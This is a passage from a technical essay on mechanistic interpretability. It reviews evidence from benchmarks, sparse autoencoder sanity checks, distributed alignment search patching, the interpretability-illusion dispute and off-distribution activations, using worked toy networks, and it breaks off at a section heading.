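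It is less clear what the ranking implies about the parts themselves. Mueller and colleagues take the lead of DAS over masks on neurons as evidence that directions across many neurons are generally better units of analysis. But some of that lead may come from DAS's freedom to choose any direction, since a mask can only keep or drop the directions it is given. They find the result unsurprising because only DAS learns its features from the proposed algorithm, and they treat its performance as a standard for the unsupervised methods to aim at.

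A fairer comparison for single neurons would be a mask over a random orthogonal basis, which has the same number of directions to select from. If neurons scored higher, that would be some reason to think the neuron axes are special in the network. Neither MIB's nor RAVEL's results table includes this control.

### A method that beats PCA and SAEs

Unsupervised decompositions don't all score alike. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) tested a *mixture of factor analysers*, which divides activations into regions and gives each region a centre and a few directions of local variation. An activation is then roughly the centre of its region plus an offset. The method finds regions without using the proposed algorithm, and a mask selects the parts to patch, as it does for PCA.

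At the best layer in Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7% on continent, 64.0% on language and 60.0% on country. PCA scored 70.0%, 56.0% and 53.0%, and SAEs were within about three points of PCA. The mixture beat masks over neurons on five of the six combinations of city attribute and model. It also scored higher than DAS on continent in both models, by 1.5 points in Gemma and half a point in Llama. But on the position variable in the multiple-choice task, it scored 80.2% in Gemma and 70.5% in Llama, while DAS scored about 92% in both.

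The size of the lead warrants some caution. Shafran and colleagues fitted their mixture on the benchmark's own training prompts, whereas the SAEs were public ones that other groups had trained on general text. They also measured their own method on the validation prompts but took the other methods' scores from MIB. Still, gaps of up to 16 points on the same task are hard to dismiss, and they show that RAVEL can distinguish between methods that do not train their directions on the hypothesis.

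The paper also ran the test with only the centres available to the mask, without the offsets. The city scores in Gemma hardly changed (86%, 64% and 59%), but the multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%. So the city attributes depended mostly on which region an activation fell in, while the position variable depended on the offsets.

A high score still doesn't single out the mixture's axes because, as Shafran and colleagues point out, rotating the local directions within a region leaves the fitted model unchanged. They therefore interpret the local subspace as a whole rather than its individual directions. This weaker version of the parts claim better matches what a patch can test.

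### SAEs with random dictionaries

If SAE entries score well because training has found the network's own directions, a dictionary of random directions should score much worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests this by randomising only the SAE and leaving the language models fully trained. This control differs from training an SAE on an untrained network.

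An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes a coefficient for each dictionary entry from the activation, and the decoder holds the direction that the coefficient multiplies. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** every direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
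- **Frozen encoder:** each entry responds to a fixed random projection of the activation, while its threshold and its direction learn.

The SAEs were trained on activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers, and layer 16 of Llama-3 8B, which has 32. Each dictionary had 32 times as many entries as the activation has dimensions, which comes to 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens of web text and had between 80 and 320 entries active on an average token. The main comparisons used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set a coefficient to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.

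The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active entries at layer 12 of Gemma. "Concept probe" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant entry, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept probe | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
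| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to match the data | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |

The researchers drew one frozen decoder's directions uniformly and the other's to follow the covariance of real activations, so the second set favours the directions along which activations vary most. Matching the covariance improved reconstruction considerably but did not improve RAVEL scores.

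Scores varied somewhat with the number of active entries. In single training runs with 160 or more active entries, fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL, and frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62. Soft-frozen decoders reached 0.78 with 320. The researchers also had a language model describe 200 randomly chosen entries and then predict from each description which texts would activate the entry. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for trained BatchTopK entries and 88% for soft-frozen ones.

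Korznikov and colleagues conclude from these results that their baselines "match fully-trained SAEs". In the abstract, the baseline score for RAVEL (0.73, against 0.72 for trained SAEs) comes from the soft-frozen decoder, while the one for the concept probe (0.69, against 0.72) comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on everything, and only the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are partly learned, matched them on RAVEL.

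### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. A direction that moves as far as the rule allows has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is a direction perpendicular to it that training can choose freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any direction the network might use. Training can raise that to about 0.6.

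Several entries together can align with a target more closely than one can. If four entries start from unrelated directions and all tilt towards the same target, their random parts partly cancel when the entries are added, while the learned parts line up. The sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the target. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below $10^{-315}$ that any soft-frozen entry can reach a given direction exactly, and they take this as formal evidence that the metrics don't require meaningful directions. But the calculation covers a single entry matching a target exactly, and the RAVEL mask can patch many entries at once.

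A follow-up by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that a little learning raises the score considerably. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.712, and at 0.95 it was 0.681. A direction at the 0.95 limit has moved only 18 degrees, but its learned part has a length of 0.31, about 15 times the typical chance overlap. The dictionary at that limit scored 0.12 more than one with completely frozen directions. Korznikov and colleagues see the stability of these scores as a weakness of the test, but it could equally mean that a slight tilt is enough to pick up much of the structure that matters for these edits.

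Soft-frozen dictionaries may also be less artificial than they seem. After 5% of training, one ordinary JumpReLU SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, though most of its directions had barely moved from their starting points. This is why the researchers chose the soft limit. If ordinary SAEs get most of their performance while their directions stay close to where they started, a soft-frozen dictionary resembles a partly trained SAE more than a random one.

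The tie on RAVEL is still a problem for the parts claim. At least 64% of the squared length of every soft-frozen direction comes from a random draw, and nobody would propose such directions as the exact ones the network uses. Yet they score as well as the trained directions, so a score of 0.72 can't certify the trained ones.

### What does a score of 0.57 mean?

The frozen decoder is the better test of random directions, but its scores are less impressive when compared with the score for leaving the activation unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues used the SAEBench version of the RAVEL score, which Karvonen and colleagues define as the average of Cause and Isolation, so an unchanged activation should score about 0.5 here too.

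A frozen decoder scores 0.57, which is 79% of a trained SAE's 0.72. If we count from 0.5 instead of zero, the frozen decoder has 0.07 to the SAE's 0.22, or about a third. That share is half at the upper end of the ranges (0.62 against 0.74) and closer to a quarter in the three-run averages. So random directions did contain something that a mask could use, but much less than the trained dictionary did. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a supervised combination of DAS and a mask, which reached 0.87 and gives some idea of how much higher than the SAEs a method can score.

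Some of the gap between frozen and trained dictionaries may come from worse reconstruction rather than worse separation of country and language. SAEBench does not add the SAE's reconstruction error back in this test, because doing so often lowered the score by about 0.02. Even with every switch in the mask shut, the later layers therefore receive the SAE's reconstruction of Paris, which omits whatever the dictionary missed. A poor reconstruction can disturb the language and other answers that should stay fixed, and can pull the score below 0.5. One frozen encoder that explained only 11% of the variance scored 0.40. To find out how much of the gap comes from reconstruction, researchers would need to report each SAE's score with the mask shut.

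The results from the other layers add little. Korznikov and colleagues describe their baselines' performance as consistent across layers and models, but at layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. One frozen decoder in Llama failed completely as an SAE, explaining none of the variance and leaving the concept probe at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, against 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same type. When a broken dictionary scores this close to a working one, a tie between baselines and trained SAEs means little. The scores may be so close because the model has already copied the information it needs from the city's name to other tokens by those layers, so editing the name has little effect.

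For layer 12 of Gemma, the paper reports ten comparisons between a restricted version and a trained SAE. The trained SAE did significantly better on RAVEL in eight of them, and both exceptions involve soft-frozen decoders. The tests are rough because each version had only three training runs, but they contradict the idea that fully random directions do as well as learned ones.

Korznikov and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their abstract. They call the work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suspect that the encoder of a near-random dictionary learns to pick useful combinations from a very large set of directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. They add that an SAE design that clearly outperformed their baselines would be stronger evidence of real features, and they recommend judging the gap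 on each measure separately. By that standard, RAVEL already provides some evidence for ordinary SAEs, at one layer of one model and against fully frozen directions. These objections don't undermine the paper's broader point that good benchmark scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found the right features. A synthetic experiment in the paper also supports that point, since most SAE designs reconstructed the data fairly well but missed most of the true directions.

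Measurement noise can't explain the difference between 0.57 and 0.72. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE for layer 12 of Gemma, and the RAVEL score was 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. RAVEL was also one of only seven measures, out of 34, that distinguished closely related SAE designs across several training runs, although the signal was small. But Chanin notes that a measure can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin compared other scores with the known true directions in synthetic data. RAVEL could not be checked this way because it requires intervening on a language model, and the synthetic data has none.

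## Can a patch create an effect the network does not normally use?

Benchmark scores measure whether the output changed as predicted, but not how the change came about. Makelov and colleagues argue that this matters because a patch can produce the right answer through a part of the network that does nothing on ordinary inputs. A researcher who takes such a patch as confirmation has mistaken a variable created by the patch for one the network already used.

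Makelov and colleagues start from two conditions for a successful patch along a single direction. The base and source activations must differ along the direction, since otherwise the patch changes nothing, and moving the activation along it must affect the output. A direction that the network uses meets both conditions, but so can the sum of two unrelated directions that meet one condition each. They call a direction *causally disconnected* if nothing later in the network depends on it, however much it varies between inputs. They call a direction *dormant* if it could affect the output but stays constant on ordinary inputs.

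### A perfect result through an idle unit

In the three-unit network, unit 1 is disconnected and unit 2 is dormant, so patching either of them alone has no effect. With 5 as the source and 1 as the base again, the difference is $(4, 0, 4)$, and patching the diagonal between the two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5.$$

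The output is the source's answer, and the same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so this direction would get an IIA of 100%. But unit 3 still has its base value of 1, and the whole change comes from the dormant unit 2.

This happens because a patch measures the difference along $v$ and adds it back along $v$. The difference comes entirely from unit 1, but part of what the patch adds changes unit 2. For a direction $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha, 0)$, the patch moves unit 2 by $4\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. The most effective direction is therefore an equal mixture of the two units, and a method like DAS, which searches for directions with the right effect on the output, is likely to find it.

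Patching units 1 and 2 together gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1, even though this larger patch includes the diagonal. It has no effect because patching the other diagonal in the same plane, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers the output by 4, which cancels the first diagonal's increase of 4. One could therefore say that the plane contains two real variables that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but think trained networks are unlikely to contain many strong features that cancel almost exactly.

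### The block between the heads

Feed-forward blocks are a natural place to look for such directions in a language model. Each block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers, then multiplies them by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. The matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation to zero. These dimensions form its *null space*, and a change within it can't affect anything later.

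Makelov and colleagues chose the block in layer 8, at the last word of the indirect-object sentences. The heads that send the signal about name order are in layers 7 and 8, and the main heads that receive it are in layers 9 and 10. The signal can travel between them along the residual stream without passing through the block, and Wang and colleagues had found that the block did not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the block's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on sentences whose names, objects, places and template had not appeared in training. They also split each direction into a part that later computations use and a part that those computations do not use, and patched each part separately.

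In the table, the first number is the average fall in the logit difference as a share of its normal value, and the second is how often the network switched to the repeated name.

| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% / 0.0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
| Connected part of the direction | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |
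| Disconnected part of the direction | 0% / 0.0% | 13.9% / 0.4% |

In the block, the disconnected part has no effect by itself, as the mathematics guarantees. Yet removing it from the direction eliminated more than two thirds of the effect. Replacing the whole block made the network slightly more confident in the right name. The two parts of the direction were also roughly equal in length (0.65 and 0.75), as the argument predicts for the most effective mixture. In the residual stream, by contrast, the direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part. (It also did more than the whole activation, which needs an explanation of its own.)

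The same thing happened with larger subspaces. Patching a trained 100-dimensional subspace of the block lowered the logit difference by 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 directions into connected and disconnected parts and patched the resulting 200 directions together. This larger space contains the original one, but patching it lowered the logit difference by only 17%, much as patching units 1 and 2 together undoes the effect of the diagonal. In the residual stream, the same step barely changed the effect (200% compared with 190%).

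The strongest evidence against the idea that the block carries name order comes from an experiment with random weights. Makelov and colleagues made a block with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the usual size, and trained a DAS direction on its activations. They left the real block in place and added to its output whatever change the patch produced in the random block's output. Patching along this direction lowered the logit difference more than patching along the direction found in the trained block. The random block was never trained, so the effect can't depend on anything it had learned about names.

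Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any feed-forward block that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block's output matrix can write in every direction of the residual stream, so some hidden direction will always produce the signal the later component responds to. The block also receives the residual stream as input, so its hidden activations will usually differ whenever the signal differs. This second claim is less certain, because the block's nonlinear function could destroy the difference. Makelov and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found that the geometry of the activations mostly survived, even within the null space, in every layer except the first.

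### Editing a fact where it is not stored

The second set of experiments tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. The network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the patch is meant to make it answer "Rome" by using the activation from "The Colosseum is in". Makelov and colleagues trained a separate DAS direction for each of 40 pairs of facts across eight relations. Patching these directions in feed-forward blocks often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they patched only the connected part, and replacing the whole block had almost no effect.

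These patches are closely related to a method for editing facts. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by adding a simple matrix $ab^\top$ to a block's output matrix $W$. For any hidden activation $x$, the edit then adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the block's output. Patching a direction $v$ adds $(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,Wv$. The two are identical at the patched token if

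$$a = (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,Wv \quad \text{and} \quad b \cdot h_{\text{base}} = 1.$$

So wherever a patch can change a fact through a dormant direction, a weight edit can too. The edits changed the answers about as often as the patches did, even though an edit is permanent and applies to every token, which might have caused problems.

Makelov and colleagues also tried the reverse, looking for a one-direction intervention that would imitate each of ROME's edits. An ordinary patch was too weak, so they had to let the direction have any length. From layer 20 to layer 35, the imitations closely matched the edits. Their measure of success, the share of the remaining probability that moved to the new answer, fell below 0.001 in every case when they removed the part of the direction in the null space.

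This could explain why ROME can edit a fact even in a layer that doesn't seem to store it, a puzzle that Hase and colleagues had reported. Using a dormant route is not a flaw in the edit, since editing is meant to change the network. But because an edit can succeed this way, its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

### What made one direction convincing

Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching. They think the DAS direction in the residual stream does represent name order, and they looked for evidence of this beyond the patching result.

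One check derived a direction without DAS, by calculating which change in the residual stream would most shift attention from one name to the other in the three heads that receive the signal. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, whereas two random directions would typically have about 0.03. Patching the calculated direction lowered the logit difference by 111.5%.

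Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so none is fully disconnected. They instead measured how much of the DAS direction lay in the 192 dimensions that affect what the same three heads attend to. That subspace contained 91% of the direction's length, compared with about half for a random direction. They also looked for the source of the signal and found that only the heads Wang and colleagues had identified as the senders had different outputs along the direction for the two name orders.

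The patch's location also helps. Everything that earlier layers contribute at the last word has to pass through the residual stream, so their signals can't bypass a patch there, unlike a patch in a feed-forward block. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS at such bottlenecks.

Together these results are much stronger evidence than the patch alone, because they connect the direction to both the heads that write it and the heads that use it. But most of the checks required knowing those heads in advance. Someone who applies DAS to a new task usually doesn't have that information, and may be doing the study to get it.

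### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu and colleagues, who include several of the developers of DAS, dispute both the evidence and the label. Their main technical objection is that a direction both sides accept can fail the test. In the three-unit network, unit 3 is supposed to be the true route. But its direction also has a disconnected part:

$$(0, 0, 1) = \underbrace{(0, -0.4, 0.8)}_{\text{disconnected}} + \underbrace{(0, 0.4, 0.2)}_{\text{connected}}.$$

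The disconnected part has no effect because $2 \cdot (-0.4) + 1 \cdot 0.8 = 0$. Patching the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the connected part gives 1.8. This would make unit 3 an illusion by the standard that Makelov and colleagues applied to GPT-2.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the connected part at its original length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the code for the original experiments rescales it to length one, and say that this would make the drop even larger. In fact, it removes the drop:

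| Patch from 5 into 1 | Output for $(0, 0, 1)$ | Output for $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full direction | 5 | 5 |
| Connected part, original length | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Connected part, rescaled | 5 | 5 |

This doesn't fix the test, at least not in the example. Without rescaling, the accepted direction does worse than the disputed one, and with rescaling the two are tied. The test can't separate them because the output is a single weighted sum, so the connected part of any direction that affects it points along $(0, 2, 1)$. A real feed-forward block has 768 outputs, so the connected parts of different directions can point different ways, and the test did separate the block from the residual stream in GPT-2. But the objection shows that losing the effect when the disconnected part is removed does not prove an illusion.

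Wu and colleagues add that a disconnected part is no reason for suspicion. The inputs to a network make its activations vary in some directions and not others, and those directions need not be perpendicular to the next matrix's null space. They agree that directions like the one in the layer-8 block will be common, but call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". They say the three-unit network can be described as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two different ways. Whether a route counts as dormant depends on which axes the researcher treats as real, as in the dispute about rotating the hidden units.

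They also object that the effect in GPT-2 was too small to count as a success. Across the four patches of the block, the network switched names in only 0% to 4.2% of cases, although it normally gets about 92% of the sentences right. In their own work on Alpaca, a larger language model, they had seen an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of around 85%. They point out that halving the logit difference can change the output very little, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

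That example is possible but far from what happened. The logit difference in the experiment averaged about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, given that four heads send the signal and three receive most of it. Results in Wu and colleagues' own reply support this point. They trained a direction on each head in layer 8 separately, and the IIA was 0% every time. This was true even for heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as important and whose removal from the full set did the most damage. A low IIA for one component therefore can't show that the component is irrelevant.

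The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is more damaging. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a direction that produced one particular answer. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design and that many directions could probably pass the test. The experiment still shows that a patch can change a fact through a dormant direction, but it provides little evidence of how often DAS would find such a direction when trained on many facts and tested on new ones. The indirect-object experiment avoids this problem because it used new sentences for testing.

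Both groups believe that the block carries hardly any information about name order, so they agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Wu and colleagues concluded this after repeating the indirect-object experiment, in which they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block. Makelov and colleagues add that a patch in such a block can still move the output a long way in the predicted direction, and the random-weight experiment shows that this can happen whatever the block has learned.

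It is reasonable to call this a fact about geometry instead of an illusion, but the term doesn't change what a patch can certify. The block may carry name order, or it may normally contribute nothing and have an effect only because of the patch. Both accounts predict the fall of 46.7%, so that result doesn't show which is correct.

### When does an unnatural activation matter?

The disputed patch in the three-unit network produces the state $(3, 2, 1)$, although every real input gives a state of the form $(x, 0, x)$. An activation that no ordinary input would produce is called an *off-distribution state*. Rejecting every patch that creates one would also rule out patching unit 3, which nobody objects to, because that patch gives $(1, 0, 5)$, another state that no real input produces.

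Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that it is hard to avoid patched states that fall outside the network's natural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. A patch that combines the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that if the natural activations form a convex shape, every swap of coordinates stays inside only when the shape is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

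Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models from the Llama family, using three common techniques: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and patching with a version of DAS. They compared natural and altered activations by *earth mover's distance*, roughly how far one cloud of points has to move to turn into the other. For all three techniques, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this doesn't make the techniques invalid, since some departures from natural activations are harmless.

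A patch is most clearly harmless when the change it makes lies in the null space of the next computation. If $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ does not change the result. A patch can also be harmless when the later layers depend only on a variable's sign. It may give the variable a value that never occurs alongside the rest of the activation, but the later layers respond normally as long as the sign is right.

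Whether a change is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. The natural state for an input of 5 is $(5, 0, 5)$. This state and both patched states give an output of 5, so the differences between them lie in the null space. But the three units contribute 0, 0 and 5 to the output in the natural state and in $(1, 0, 5)$, while in $(3, 2, 1)$ they contribute 0, 4 and 1. The disputed patch is therefore harmless to the claim that changing this layer can change the network's answer to 5, but harmful to any claim about which unit normally provides that answer. Grant and colleagues make this point more generally, noting that a change in the null space doesn't alter the result of a matrix multiplication but can still undermine claims about its individual terms.

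### A hidden unit that switches on

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which the harm is easier to see. It takes four numbers and computes three hidden units, where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}
$$

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero. Classes A and B each have two natural states. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and the intervention adds this difference to each B state.

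| State | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B state, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both B states into A, so it looks like a complete success. For the first B state, it works entirely through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural input. For the second, it works through $u_1$, which is also active for one of the natural A states. Someone who looked only at the answers could not tell that the two results came from different mechanisms.

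An activated pathway can also change the network's answers in contexts the researcher has not tested. Grant and colleagues extend this network with a third possible answer, C, and a number representing the context. On natural inputs, the network never answers C while the context value is below 1. After the intervention on the first B state, it answers C whenever the value is above 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts below 0.75 would see the expected answer and miss the change. Testing every context is impossible in a real language model, so Grant and colleagues recommend at least varying the context and reporting how far the patched activations depart from natural ones outside the null space.

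### Keeping patched activations close to natural ones

They propose penalising unnatural activations while DAS is training. Suppose a patch is meant to produce a state in which one variable has the value $u$ and another has the value $w$. The researcher finds natural inputs that already have those values and averages their activations to get a target. An extra term in the training objective, the *counterfactual latent loss*, then penalises both the distance and the angle between the patched activation and this target.

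Grant and colleagues first added this term to an existing DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they gave it a small weight, patched activations moved closer to natural ones and the IIA did not fall. In this case at least, DAS could reach its score without the more unnatural states.

They then built an artificial task with ten classes arranged on a grid, where they knew which two dimensions mattered. They applied the loss only to the dimensions that carry the variables and compared the result with the usual DAS objective. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA was above 99% for both. This is further evidence that a high IIA doesn't guarantee natural activations.

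The distance did help predict performance on new classes. Grant and colleagues trained directions on one group of four classes and tested them on another. Over 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. IIA was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance. The runs used three different training objectives, so some of this relationship may reflect other differences between the objectives.

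The method cannot target harmful departures specifically, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. Averaging natural activations can also produce a bad target. In the network with the ReLU units, the average of the two A states is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. All three hidden units are zero there, so the network doesn't classify it as A. A patch that matched this target exactly would fail, even though the variable is real.

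Trying the loss on the layer-8 block in GPT-2 would be informative, but Grant and colleagues did not run this test. If the direction in the block depends on a dormant route, forcing the patched activations to stay natural should remove most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream should keep working. If the direction in the block kept its effect, that would be evidence against a dormant route, but, like whole-state patching, it couldn't settle which parts of the activation the network uses.

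## Why can a learned part change the output more than the whole state?

In the indirect-object experiment, patching one DAS direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole activation lowered it by 123.6%. This is odd because the direction is only one part of the activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that the excess comes largely from the objective researchers use to train the direction. Another possible explanation is that DAS has isolated the right variable and left out interfering information.

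The largest collection of such cases comes from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), which compared methods on 29 grammatical tasks in the Pythia language models. In one task, the base sentence starts "The author near the senators" and should continue with "is", while the source starts "The authors near the senators" and should continue with "are". Each method supplies one direction, and its score is how far patching that direction moves the logit difference towards the source's answer, using the best position in the sentence at each layer and averaging over layers. In Pythia-1B, DAS scored 10.74, compared with 3.66 for a linear probe, 2.07 for the first principal component and 0.03 for a random direction.

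In the paper's appendix, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching at every model size. Some of the gaps are very large. In one task, the model has to predict a new clause after "While the lawyers lost the plans" but a full stop after "The lawyers lost the plans". Whole-state patching in Pythia-410M scored 5.00, equivalent to multiplying the odds of the source's answer by about 150. DAS scored 22.47, equivalent to multiplying them by more than five billion.

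Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, trained a direction that separates positive film reviews from negative ones. In Pythia-1.4B, patching this direction had 109.8% of the effect of swapping the entire review. Their code patches the direction at every position of a layer. Patching the whole state at all those positions would have exactly 100% of the effect, because the later layers would receive the same input as in the source run.

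### How the other parts can push the output back

As before, patching a direction $d$ adds $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, where $\Delta$ is the source activation minus the base activation. If $w$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, the effect is, to first order,

$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

For a complete set of orthogonal directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the added vectors sum to $\Delta$, so the effects sum to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole-state patch. The effect of any one direction is therefore

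$$e(d_1) \approx w \cdot \Delta - \sum_{i=2}^{n} e(d_i).$$

It exceeds the whole-state effect exactly when the other effects add up to a negative number. (Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient halfway between base and source, which makes the estimate for the whole state more accurate.)

In the three-unit network, $w = (0, 2, 1)$, and patching from 5 into 1 gives $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$. The output is linear, so the formulas are exact. The table shows the most effective direction and two directions orthogonal to it.

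| Direction patched | What the patch adds to (1, 0, 1) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) | (2.00, 2.53, 3.26) | 8.32 |
| (−0.60, 0.76, −0.22) | (2.00, −2.53, 0.74) | −4.32 |
| (−2, −1, 2)/3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| All three | (4, 0, 4) | 4 |

Unit 2 is zero in both the base and the source, but patching along the best direction raises it to 2.53. Because unit 2 has a weight of 2 in the output, this accounts for 5.06 of the change of 8.32. Patching along the opposing direction lowers unit 2 by the same amount, so patching both leaves it at zero. This opposition comes from how the researcher split the activation, not from a mechanism in the network that suppresses the output. Such a direction can also be found without training, since one of the arbitrary directions tried earlier, $(2, 1, 2)/3$, had an effect of 7.11.

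In other cases the opposition could be real. If an activation also carried a second variable that favoured the base's answer, leaving that variable out would be a good way to isolate the first. The addition works the same way in both cases, so a larger effect from the learned part than from the whole state is not evidence for either explanation.

### Calculating the largest effect in advance

A researcher usually wants the average effect over many pairs of inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz collect the relevant information in one matrix, where the average runs over pairs:

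$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\right)\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}[e(d)] \approx d^\top M d.$$

The trace of $M$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the average effect of whole-state patching. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the largest average effect that any single direction can have, and the matching eigenvector is that direction. For the one pair in the example,

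$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 & 4 \\ 2 & 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its trace is 4 and its eigenvalues are 8.32, 0 and −4.32, the effects in the table.

With a single pair, the maximum depends only on the lengths of $w$ and $\Delta$ and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\lambda_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right), \qquad \frac{\lambda_1}{w \cdot \Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

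The direction that changes the output most lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. In the example, the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ is about 72 degrees, and patching along the halfway direction changes the output 2.08 times as much as patching the whole state. At 80 degrees, the ratio would be 3.38. At 90 degrees, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has one. The disputed direction in GPT-2's layer-8 block, where whole-state patching did almost nothing, resembles the 90-degree case.

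A learned part may not change the output more than the whole state does when pairs differ from one another. Suppose the output depends on one axis for half the pairs and on a perpendicular axis for the other half, and each pair changes along its own axis. The best single direction then reaches only half the whole-state effect. Something similar happened in indirect-object sentences with twenty different names. DAS with one direction reached 15–23% of the whole-state effect, depending on the model, but with 16 directions it reached 113–160%.

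### What happens when only the objective changes?

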